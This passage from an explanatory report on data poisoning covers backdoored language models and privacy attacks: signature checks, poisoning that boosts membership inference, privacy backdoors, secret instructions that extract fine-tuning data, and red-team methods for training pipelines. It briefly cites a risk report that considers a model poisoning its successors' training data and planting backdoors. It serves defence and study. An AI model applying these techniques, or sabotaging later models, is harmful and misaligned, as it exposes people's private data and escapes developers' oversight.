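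| Attack | Would checking the original developer's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder swaps the file after the developer signs it | Yes |
| Someone edits a few weights and passes the file off as the original | Yes |
| A look-alike publisher signs a poisoned model | Only if the user notices that the signature belongs to someone else |
| The developer unknowingly signs a model trained on poisoned data | No |
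| The user adds a poisoned adapter or autoencoder | No, because it is a separate file |
| The developer publishes a model that turns malicious when compressed | No |

The signature also stops being useful once the company fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning legitimately changes the weights. The company then has to sign its own version and keep a *provenance record* of which file it started from, what data it used and which code it ran. This record helps investigators trace a problem to its source, but anyone who relies on it has to trust that the entries are true.

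Repeating the training and comparing the weights is rarely a workable way to check a provenance record, because small differences in hardware and software change the result and large training runs cost too much to repeat. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, data and random seeds at every step, but acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 140 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes for the weights alone.

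Hashes are also less useful during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare them with. A developer can sign each saved checkpoint and verify it before training resumes, which would catch a swap made in between. For released models, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the hash of the model on the servers and requiring several people to approve any replacement.

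### Is weight tampering easy to spot?

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to weights as a lesser threat because such changes leave obvious traces. Setting many weights to zero is conspicuous. Adding random noise makes the loss jump, which the developer can detect by comparing the new loss with the one recorded for the same checkpoint. They worry more about model swaps, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one.

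Their argument holds for their examples, which are forms of sabotage, but it doesn't extend to careful edits. Liu's backdoors raised perplexity on ordinary text by an average of 0.43%, an increase of about 0.004 in the loss. Average scores on seven multiple-choice tests barely changed. One edit changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights, and some of the broader edits altered the overall size of the affected matrix by less than 0.6%. However, one of the 18 edits lowered its model's score on a mathematics test by more than six points. Liu and colleagues did not try methods designed to find backdoors, so their results show only that routine checks are inadequate.

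A developer who has kept the original file doesn't need to look for such traces, because comparing hashes reveals any edit, however careful, as well as a complete swap. Signed checkpoints, which Banerjee and Aarne propose as a defence against swaps, therefore also protect against the edits that their argument overlooks. Their ranking of the two threats makes little practical difference to a large AI company that controls its own checkpoints.

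It matters more to the company building the bank's chatbot. If the company downloads a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, the weights are supposed to differ from the original. A hash comparison will show that the weights differ, but it can't distinguish changes that improved the model from changes that planted a backdoor.

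## How can poisoning make a model reveal private data?

When a company fine-tunes a downloaded chatbot on its customers' messages, the weights can store pieces of those messages, even if no one attacks the model. *TRAP* (2026) describes how fine-tuned language models memorise sensitive details, and notes that federated learning doesn't prevent this because the shared weights carry what the model has memorised. Poisoning can make the leak much worse and let an attacker choose whose data the model reveals.

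### Was this record in the training data?

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only this one fact about it, which can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the training data has the disease.

The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member of the training set. The attacker picks a threshold and labels every record with a loss below it a member.

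Researchers usually judged such attacks by accuracy, the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, explain why this is misleading. Suppose an attacker has one record for each of 20,000 people, half of them members. Attack A is always right about a known group of 20 people and guesses at random for everyone else, so on average it gets 20 + 9,990 = 10,010 right. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, so it also averages 10,010. The two attacks have the same accuracy, even though A exposes 20 people and B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

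Two other figures show the difference better:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{members the attack flags}}{\text{all members}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{non-members the attack flags}}{\text{all non-members}}$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend setting the threshold so that the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate at that point. When they tested the simple loss attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, it had an accuracy of 60% but found none of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Some photographs are so easy to classify that their loss is low whether or not the model trained on them. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, the attack was right only 48% of the time.

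A stronger attack corrects for how easy each record is. The attacker trains *shadow models*, stand-ins for the target model, half of them with the record in their training data and half without. They fit a bell curve to the losses in each group, then check which curve better explains the real model's loss $\ell$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record was in the data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record was not})}$$

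At low false positive rates, this attack succeeded about ten times as often as earlier ones.

### Making a record stand out

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, asked whether an attacker who can add training examples could make somebody else's record easier to detect. To do this, the attacker needs the presence of the victim's record to change the model as much as possible. Adding more copies of the record would not help, because the model would memorise it whether or not the victim's copy was there, and the attacker would learn nothing.

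Poisoning can let an attacker find out whether a particular record is in a model's training data. Suppose a simple classifier labels each input by a vote among the five most similar training examples. The attacker adds four copies of the target record, two with the correct label and two with the same wrong one, plus a near-copy with that wrong label. The attacker then queries the model once with the target record. If the record was already in the data, the five most similar examples are that record and the four copies, and the correct label wins 3 to 2. If it wasn't, the near-copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins 3 to 2.

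Neural networks don't have such a clear tie-breaker, but a similar method works. The attacker adds several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to predict that label, so the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that strongly affects the weights. In one case, models that had trained on a photograph of a ship were 99.99% to 100% confident in the correct label, and models that hadn't were 99.98% to 100% confident. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% with the original and 0% to 2.4% without it, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the original was in the training data.

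The main experiment targeted 250 random CIFAR-10 photographs. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models, each on the poison plus a random half of the collection, about 25,000 images. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 127 as shadow models. The table also includes two other experiments, and all its rates are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the attacker wants to know | Poison added | True positive rate without poison | True positive rate with poison |
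|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen photograph was in the data | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% | 59% |
| The same, for the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect | 4 mislabelled copies | 0.1% | 43% |
| Whether any of another party's photographs were in the data | Half of all the training data | 9% | 16% |
| The gender of a person in census records | 16 mislabelled copies | 1% | 30% |

When the attacker identified half of the members, poisoning reduced the false positive rate from 24% to 0.05%. On a list of 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, the attack would correctly flag 500 members with or without poison, but poisoning would cut the number of non-members wrongly flagged from 24,000 to 50.

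The second row is the most troubling because people with unremarkable records are normally the least vulnerable to membership inference. Poisoning turned those records into outliers. It made little difference for the photographs that were already easiest to detect, 73% of which the attack found without poisoning.

Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. With 16 mislabelled copies, an attack that used no shadow models and applied one confidence threshold to every record had a 43% success rate, compared with 0.1% without poisoning. An attacker who had only a similar photograph, not the exact one, could still keep more than 60% of the success rate.

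However, Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to hide the poison, and several copies of one record with the same wrong label are unusual in a dataset. Test accuracy also fell from 92% to 88% when they attacked all 250 photographs at once, although an attacker with one target would reduce it much less.

The third row matters for organisations that pool their data. Two hospitals can use *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method that lets them train a shared model without showing each other their records. The method keeps the records private during training, but the finished model can still leak information about them, and each hospital chooses what data it enters. A dishonest hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still learn more about the other's patients by mislabelling its own data.

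### Extracting a secret from a language model

The same team also tried to recover a secret number that appears once in a language model's training text. They inserted a made-up passage ending in a random six-digit number into about three million tokens from Wikipedia, then trained small versions of GPT-2 on the text. The attacker knew the passage except for the number, and ranked all one million possibilities by the probability the model assigned to each, compared with shadow models.

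The attacker's poison repeated the passage 64 times, each time followed by zeros instead of the secret. This works like a wrong label, because the model learns to predict zeros and the one true continuation stands out. If the attacker could also choose the text before the secret, such as a form the victim fills in, they needed fewer than 230 guesses for half of the secrets. Without poison, the median was 9,018 guesses.

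The poison helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret. The models were also small and trained on far less text than commercial ones, so the results are better evidence of how the attack works than of the risk to a particular chatbot.

*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that ordinary backdoors, which are meant to cause wrong answers, influenced membership inference less than poison aimed at particular records.

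### Learning about a whole group

Some secrets concern the dataset as a whole rather than any single record. A competitor might want to know what share of a lender's customers come from one region. Inferring such a share from a trained model is called *property inference*. *SNAP* (2022) treats this as deciding whether a fraction $t_0$ or $t_1$ of the training records has the property. If $t_0$ is zero, the task is to decide whether the dataset contains any records with the property.

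Poison can make a model's answers depend on that share. Suppose a lender has 900 honest records, and the attacker adds 100 fake applicants from the region, all labelled "approve". Among the honest applicants from the region, the lender approved 30%. Assume the model gives everyone from the region the majority answer for that region:

- If the region makes up 10% of the honest records, it has 90 applicants, 27 of them approved. With the fakes, 127 of 190 are approvals, or 67%, and the model answers "approve".
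- If it makes up 30%, it has 270 applicants, 81 of them approved. With the fakes, 181 of 370 are approvals, or 49%, and the model answers "reject".

Without the poison, the model would answer "reject" in both cases. With it, one answer tells the attacker which share is right.

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) tested an attack that needs only the model's labels, not its confidence scores, on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. The attack guessed correctly more than 90% of the time when 9% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. It can also infer properties that aren't columns in the dataset, such as what fraction of a spam filter's training emails had a negative tone, which the attacker could judge from the words. Controlling a tenth of the data is hard for an outsider but plausible for one of several companies training a model together.

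### Models built to remember

In a *privacy backdoor*, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model so that it leaks the private data a victim later fine-tunes it on. The attacker doesn't need access to that data to plant the backdoor.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) shows how poisoning can improve membership inference. The attacker has a list of records and wants to know which ones a victim will later train on. For language models, the attacker first trains the model to memorise every record on the list. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memorisation of the records in the victim's data, while its memorisation of the others fades. For image models, the attacker instead raises the loss on every target record, and fine-tuning lowers it again only for the records the victim trains on.

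Wen and colleagues tested a language model with 125 million weights on records containing personal details. At a false positive rate of 1%, poisoning raised the true positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4% without changing the model's loss on ordinary text. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the true positive rate rose from 18.8% to 50.3%. Fine-tuning the language model with LoRA, which changes the model less, reduced the rate to 32.6%, compared with 2.0% for a clean model. The personal records appeared ten times each in the fine-tuning data, which made them easier to memorise than records that appear once.

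Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered the training examples themselves. Their *data trap* is a single artificial neuron that the attacker sets to respond to very few inputs. When an input $x$ activates it, one training step changes its weights $w$ and its bias $b$ (a constant that it adds) by

$$\Delta w = -\eta g\,x \qquad\qquad \Delta b = -\eta g$$

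where $g$ is the gradient reaching the neuron. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$. If the input is (3, 5) and $\eta g$ is 2, the weights change by (–6, –10) and the bias by –2, and the division gives back (3, 5).

Thousands of later training steps could overwrite the captured input, so the attacker makes the gradient large enough to switch the neuron off permanently. The input then stays in the weights until the attacker reads them. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of recognisable images and nearly complete sentences from image and text classifiers. They reported only the runs in which the traps didn't ruin the fine-tuning, and even in those runs the model lost some accuracy. The attacker also had to see the finished weights, except in very simple networks, where fewer than 10,000 queries were enough.

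### Stealing fine-tuning data from current chatbots

Few companies publish the weights of a model they have fine-tuned on private data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that an attacker can recover the data without the weights, just by talking to the finished chatbot.

Before releasing a model, an attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data that starts with a given word. A developer then fine-tunes the model on their own questions and answers. The model still follows the instruction, but now it repeats the developer's questions. In tests on Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word in the best realistic case, and 94.9% when the attacker knew the words the questions began with. The backdoor changed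 scores on a standard knowledge test by no more than one point.

The attack depends on a default setting in some popular training programs, which calculate the loss on users' questions as well as on the answers, so the model learns to write the questions too. Leaving the questions out of the loss should therefore remove much of what the attack relies on. Zhang and colleagues tried longer fine-tuning and other defences, but none stopped the attack without making the model substantially worse.

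(A backdoor can also expose data that the model receives while in use, as with the agents that uploaded credentials. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that respect privacy on ordinary prompts and leak personal information when a trigger appears.)

### Stealing from participants in federated learning

In federated learning, the server sends participants the model, so a dishonest server can modify it to reveal their private data. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid such modifications in an adapter that participants train on their own text.

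Language models are usually trained with Adam, which bases each training step partly on earlier ones. If several records changed the same neuron, their traces would blend together. Shi and colleagues therefore gave the adapter thousands of neurons and set each to respond to a narrow band of inputs, so that most records had a neuron to themselves. The adapter adds the same amount to every number in a list, and the model then subtracts the list's average, which cancels the addition and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

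Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of all updates, didn't stop the attack. The server sent the working traps to one victim and gave everyone else a version whose neurons almost never activated, so the sum contained little except the victim's update.

With ten participants holding 800 records each, the server recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's records, depending on the model, the dataset and the training method. (The paper's abstract gives 59% to 79%.) With plain gradient descent, the recovered text was almost perfect. With a version of Adam, many small words were wrong, but a reader could usually follow the meaning. The server needed public text similar to the victim's data to set the neurons. When it used general-knowledge questions to attack a medical dataset, it recovered only 25% to 47% of the records.

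The adapter contains rows of identical weights, which participants could look for. They could also compare their copies, because the server must send out different versions to attack a single victim.

Participants in federated learning can also use poisoning to learn about each other's private data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attackers who add crafted examples to the training data and infer whether a particular record was used in training from how these examples change the model's loss.

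### Differential privacy

All of these attacks on individual records need one record to have a noticeable effect on the model. *Differential privacy* limits that effect. A training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$, called the *privacy budget*, sets how much one record can change the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Take $S$ to be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member". The definition then becomes a limit on membership inference:

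$$\text{true positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is negligible and the false positive rate is 0.1%, a budget of 1 limits the true positive rate to 0.27%, and a budget of 3 limits it to 2%. With a budget of 8, the formula gives 298%, which is no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%.

The usual way to achieve this is *DP-SGD*. At each training step, the program clips each example's gradient to a maximum size $C$, which limits how much one record can contribute. It then adds the gradients together and adds random noise proportional to $C$, which hides whether any one record contributed.

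The guarantee holds even when the data is poisoned, because the definition covers every possible dataset, including one full of mislabelled copies. Even if the attacker chooses $D$, adding the victim's record changes the probabilities by no more than the formula allows. For the same reason, the guarantee holds for fine-tuning data even if the starting model contains traps.

Differential privacy only works if the developer runs the clipping and the noise correctly, so an attacker who can change the training code can remove the protection. In federated learning, noise that the server adds doesn't protect participants against a dishonest server, so they would have to add their own. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If a customer wrote 50 messages and each counts as a record, the privacy budget for that customer is 50 times as large. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts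 about a whole group, since removing one person barely changes the group's share of the data. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) warns that it may not stop property inference.

Many developers chose large privacy budgets because they thought real attacks would fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered model can remove this safety margin. They built image models in which only the target record activated a particular neuron, so that all of the record's permitted influence went into a few weights. An attacker who could only query the finished model then learned almost as much as the theoretical limit allows. They conclude that budgets above 8, which at least one real federated system has used, are unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the source of the model.

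A smaller privacy budget requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy falls most when the training dataset is small, because the same noise is larger relative to the sum of fewer gradients. Clipping also makes the model learn less from rare examples, because they often have the largest gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler defence, which caps each example's loss and adds no noise. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of mislabelled copies, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A very strict cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it also lowered test accuracy from 91% to 87%. Poison could still triple the attack's success rate under the strict cap, and without noise there is no guarantee against a better attack.

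### What a privacy red team measures

To measure how much poisoning increases a model's leakage of private data, a privacy red team invents a set of records, adds a random half to the training data, and trains the model twice, once with poison and once without. The team runs the same membership attack on both models, sets each threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, and compares the true positive rates.

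The test needs a lot of records because chance has a large effect on the result when there are few false alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.1% means only one false alarm among 1,000 records left out of training, compared with ten among 10,000.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard test often requires training too many shadow models to be practical. *TRAP* uses less compute by training only one reference model, with the same recipe, on the other half of the data. It then measures how much more likely each sensitive detail is under the first model than under the reference model.

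If the developer claims differential privacy, the testers can compare their attack's true positive rate with the limit given by the formula. A rate clearly above the limit means the noise, the clipping or the calculation of the privacy budget is wrong. The guarantee could still be false if the rate is below the limit, because a better attack might exceed it.

To check a downloaded model, testers can fine-tune it and a trusted copy of the original on the same invented records. They may notice a difference between the two even without knowing which records an attacker targeted. Wen and colleagues found that their backdoor also raised the true positive rate to about 66% for similar records that weren't on the attacker's list. (The paper prints 0.664%, but the figures beside it show that this is a fraction.) Zhang's backdoor would be harder to find this way, because it responds to an instruction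 that the testers don't have, and asking the model for its training data in ordinary words was not a reliable check.

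## How does a red team test a training pipeline?

Red teams that test for poisoning have two separate jobs. In the first, they try to get poison into the pipeline by planting invented records, so they know what to look for when training ends. In the second, they *audit* someone else's model, which may already contain poison, and have to work out what it has learned without knowing what to look for.

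Success at one job is little evidence of success at the other. Even if a developer's filters catch everything a red team plants this month, the developer may still be using a model that somebody poisoned last year. A model can also pass an audit when any contractor could poison the pipeline that produced it.

### Permission and isolation

Before attacking, the red team agrees with the system's owner on what it may touch, when it must stop and who will know about the exercise. Computer-security teams call these terms the *rules of engagement* and routinely write them down. AI red teams seem to do this less. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on ordinary cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a preparation stage before the attack, and none of the cyber papers reported attacking an AI component. Some teams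 may have prepared carefully without reporting it, but AI and cyber red teams can clearly learn from each other.

Poisoning exercises need firm rules because a planted example can end up in later datasets and affect every model trained on them, whereas a hostile prompt affects one conversation. The red team therefore works on a copy of the pipeline, with its own storage and processors and no way for its models to reach customers.

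*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes a similar precaution in testing the AI of the Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel used by the Royal Navy and the University of Plymouth. The testers put a mock-up of the Bauza's software on a second boat and attacked the collision model there, which reduced the risk of serious damage.

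Walter and colleagues' checklist, RED-AI, has five stages: agree on the scope, gather information and build a threat model, attack, report, and retest after the owner has made changes. They say it uncovered weaknesses ranging from poisoning to patches that fool a vision system. They published only highlights, partly to protect confidential information, so outsiders can't tell how much the checklist missed.

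### Choosing an attacker to imitate

The threat model narrows the exercise so that the team doesn't have to cover every attack in the literature. For the company described earlier, which fine-tunes a downloaded model into a chatbot for a bank, one exercise might imitate a contractor who can submit a few hundred example conversations but has never seen the company's filters. Another might imitate an engineer who can edit the training code. The team can check MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques against AI systems, for attacks they might have forgotten.

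Fabian and Crisp (2023), writing about Google's AI red team in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, distinguish red teaming, in which testers pursue an attacker's goal from beginning to end, from narrower tests of one component. In one of their examples, developers protect an essay-grading model against prompt injection but forget to restrict access to the model itself, so a student retrains it to give top marks to any essay containing a certain word. In a second version, the student gets the same result by altering the training data.

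These are illustrative scenarios from 2023, and the report gives no results from Google's own exercises. Its main lesson about poisoning is that ordinary access controls can prevent much of it. In both versions, the student needed permission to change something, and nobody had checked who had that permission.

### Mapping who can change what

The red team's next task is to list everything that goes into the model, and everyone who can change it. For the bank's chatbot, the list might look like this:

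| What goes in | Who could change it | What the red team tries on its copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the web | Anyone who can publish a page | Add canaries to a saved copy of the pages |
| Example conversations | Contractors and their staff | Submit canaries through a test contractor account |
| Customer feedback | Anyone with an account | Send coordinated ratings from test accounts |
| Downloaded models and adapters | Outside publishers | Offer a file with the wrong signature |
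| Filters and training code | Engineers and the maintainers of outside libraries | Propose a harmless but unauthorised change |
| Saved checkpoints | Engineers and system administrators | Swap one for a marked copy |

The second column often differs from the official list of permissions. A service account may still have access that nobody has used for a year, or a contractor's upload folder may feed straight into the training set. The red team can find these routes by trying to write a harmless file to each location.

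### Two kinds of canary

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking that a filter still works by planting canaries that it should already recognise as malicious. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter, for example by replacing it with a weaker version or corrupting the data used to train it. Passing the test doesn't show that the filter would catch every kind of malicious data.

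To find out what a competent attacker could get past a working filter, the red team needs canaries the filter wasn't designed to catch. For the bank's chatbot, each canary could be an ordinary conversation about a savings account that doesn't exist, in which the assistant uses an invented word. The name of the account is the trigger and the invented word is the behaviour. Learning this behaviour wouldn't harm customers, and the testers can automatically count how often the word appears.

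The canaries should differ from one another as much as an attacker's examples would, or deduplication may remove them. The team also needs a private register with a hash of each canary so that it can find them all afterwards.

Harmless canaries can make a filter look worse than it is, because a filter that searches for dangerous instructions won't find any in a conversation about a savings account. The team can also include canaries that look dangerous but aren't, such as a command that sends a dummy password to an address inside the test network, and report results for the two groups separately.

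### A worked example

The company wants to know how many poisoned conversations a contractor would have to submit to plant a backdoor. To find out, it needs to measure how many canaries must be in the training data for the model to learn the behaviour, and what share of submitted canaries reaches the training data.

For the first, the red team skips the filter and puts an exact number of canaries into the training data. It tries 0, 50, 100, 250 and 500, and trains three models with different random seeds for each number, making 15 runs. Before starting, it decides that an attack has worked if the invented word appears in at least 80% of replies to triggered questions. The results here are made up for illustration:

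| Canaries in the training data | Attack success rate in the three runs | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0%, 1%, 0% | 91.3% |
| 100 | 3%, 22%, 6% | 91.0% |
| 250 | 88%, 95%, 91% | 91.1% |
| 500 | 97%, 99%, 98% | 90.9% |

The runs without canaries show how often the behaviour appears anyway. An invented word should never appear by chance, but a preference for a well-known brand might. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes.

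For the second measurement, the team submits 200 canaries through the test contractor account and finds 120 of them in the data that comes out of the filter, a pass rate of 60%. If the model needs $k$ canaries and a share $p$ gets through, the attacker has to submit about

$$n = \frac{k}{p} = \frac{250}{0.6} \approx 417$$

Submitting 417 conversations gets 250 through on average, so the attacker would fall short nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 250 through, they would need to submit about 445. The 60% pass rate is also an estimate. With 200 canaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%, so the number of submissions needed to get 250 through on average could be anywhere from about 375 to 470. These calculations assume that each canary passes or fails independently, but canaries written in the same style tend to pass or fail together.

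The largest uncertainty is in the figure of 250, which is the smallest number tested that worked. The true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. If it were just above 100, the attacker would need only about 170 submissions. A few more runs at 150 and 200 would narrow the range.

Three seeds are also a small sample. If a given number of canaries had only a 37% chance of planting the backdoor, all three runs would still succeed about 5% of the time. The team should therefore do most of its extra runs near the threshold, where Pallakonda and colleagues found results varied widely from seed to seed.

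Banerjee and Aarne do the same division for a hypothetical, much larger model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents have to get through, the attacker must publish 250,000. At their assumed 1,150 tokens per document, this is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters are not enough, though 250,000 documents are still a lot to publish unnoticed.

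Their example also assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it wrongly discarded 1% of the data, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. A red team should report the share of good text the filter removes alongside the pass rate, because a developer could improve the pass rate just by discarding more data.

### What small runs leave open

The pass rate is the easier of the two measurements to trust. Running a few hundred canaries through a filter takes little compute, so the team can test the one that a full-sized training run would use.

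The number of canaries needed is much harder to extrapolate to a frontier model. The 250-document result comes from simple backdoors in models with at most 13 billion weights. A red team can train models of several sizes and check whether the number stays constant, but it still has to extrapolate from the largest model it can afford to train. The number also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which may differ in the full-sized run.

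Small models also can't learn everything that large ones can. A model that had never learned about the Terminator films, for example, would probably resist the backdoor based on them, but that wouldn't show that a larger model would resist it too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists, as an open research question, which attacks can beat the best current defences and how that changes as models become more capable.

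A small test should include every training stage that the real model goes through, even if each stage is much shorter. A test that stops after pre-training may miss a backdoor that appears only when the model learns to act as an agent, as happened in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. It may also flag a behaviour that later training would have removed.

### Testing code, checkpoints and people

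A red team needs separate tests for an attacker who changes the code or the model file, because canaries in the data don't cover those attacks. To test code review, a member of the red team can propose a change that adds a second, harmless term to the loss and see whether the reviewer asks what it is for. They can also change the order of the training examples and see whether the logs record it.

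While training is paused, the team tests the checkpoints by replacing one with a copy trained on canaries. If the signature checks work, training won't resume. The team can make the same kind of swap on a copy of the servers that run the finished chatbot. If the company requires several people to approve a release, the red team can try to release a model with only one approval.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could swap the system message instead of the model. If a phrase in the system message triggers a backdoor, adding that phrase would activate the backdoor for every user at once. A check that covers only the weights would not detect the swap.

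For stored training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage and regular hash checks. The red team changes a single record and measures how long it takes someone to notice, because a monthly check can miss a change made the day before training starts.

Some of these controls have drawbacks that the red team should record. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work on filters among separate teams, so that one dishonest employee can't learn how all the filters work. They acknowledge that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates knowledge of the whole system in a few people.

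### Reporting and cleaning up

The report should state how far each attempt got, what stopped it and how long that took. Walter and colleagues add that the report should list anything the team couldn't test properly and any assumptions it made. Otherwise, the owner may think an untested route is safe.

Sinha and colleagues note that ordinary software flaws often have small fixes, but many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For those weaknesses, they recommend adding layers of protection around the model and allowing more time before disclosing them. Poisoning exercises usually find both kinds. For example, a developer can add a missing signature check in a day, but nobody knows how to build a filter that recognises all well-written poisoned text.

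To clean up, the team uses its register to find and delete every canary, including those in backups, cached copies and datasets derived from the original. It deletes the models trained on the canaries, closes the test accounts and confirms that the hashes of the remaining files match those from before the exercise. Once the owner has fixed the problems, the team repeats the attacks that worked.

A red team that posts a canary on the public web can't reliably withdraw it, because other developers may already have collected it. The web-poisoning experiments by Graf's and Carlini's teams avoided this problem by not putting any poison online.

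### Software that does part of the work

An exercise like the one above involves dozens of training runs, and small differences in their settings can make the results impossible to compare. NIST distributes Dioptra, a free software platform for running attacks on machine-learning models and recording each experiment. It helps testers repeat a measurement, but they still have to choose realistic attacks.

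Language models can now help to create the attacks. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, built an agent that chooses a trigger, writes poisoned examples, revises any that look unnatural and starts the fine-tuning. They present it as a red-teaming tool. In one test, the backdoor made a model recommend a particular brand when a user mentioned a general type of product. The table shows how often it worked with different numbers of poisoned examples:

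| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 46% | 31% |
| 50 | 66% | 74% | 63% |
| 100 | 89% | 93% | 82% |
| 200 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

Success rose with the number of examples in all three models, but the design has two weaknesses that a red team could easily avoid. The published comparison starts at 10 examples rather than zero, so it doesn't show how often a clean model would have named the brand. The percentage of the dataset also rose with the number of examples, from 1% for 10 to 20% for 200, so the results can't separate the two effects.

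Hand-designed backdoors worked about as well with 200 examples. The agent's main advantage is that it saves labour, so a red team can test many more triggers and behaviours than it could write itself. Li and colleagues found that standard defences, including further fine-tuning and pruning, often left the success rate above 60%.

### What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers have published far more about attacks on their finished models than about attempts to poison their training. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal system that attacks the company's own models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts the next attempt, to find prompt injections before users encounter them. This tests how the model responds to hostile input but doesn't cover what an outsider could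 teach it during training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, covers the monitoring of training data and includes a section on red-teaming the monitoring of reinforcement learning. In a risk report on the same model, Anthropic considers a less familiar attacker, the model itself. The possible routes to harm it examines include a model poisoning its successors' training data and leaving backdoors in code to help those successors.

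A red team can imitate this attacker too. AI agents already write code and training data for their developers, so the map of who can change what should list them alongside the engineers. The team can give an agent the same permissions in the copied pipeline, instruct it to plant canaries, and see whether the usual reviews catch them.

Anthropic also took part in the 250-document study, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study used models trained for research and did not test a company's own data collection or filtering. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat training data as manufacturers treat their supplies, by checking sources more carefully, filtering harder and testing more thoroughly after training.

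### A proposal for government-led exercises

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise red-team exercises at the leading AI companies. Their model is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The team showed that existing defences were inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit the exercise with leading to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

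Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's data stores, computers and development systems. Specialist security firms would start with access already granted and try to sabotage or backdoor a model. The work would be split this way because few people are expert in both breaking into systems and tampering with models.

The drawback is that neither team carries out a complete attack. A real intruder might get into the data store but not learn enough about the filters to write useful poison, or might set off an alarm while trying. Fabian and Crisp recommend combining security and AI experts in one team where possible. Sinha and colleagues also argue for this, reasoning that attackers look for the weakest part of the whole system. A divided exercise is easier to staff, but a company should follow it with at least one joint attempt.

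The model attacks would take place on isolated replicas, because damage to a real training run could cost millions of dollars. In the first round, the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one, to find the weakest set of defences that still stops the attack. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure whether replicas are realistic enough.

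The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, although companies would share anonymised lessons. Secrecy makes sense for a list of unrepaired weaknesses, but it would prevent outside researchers from checking whether the tests were any good.

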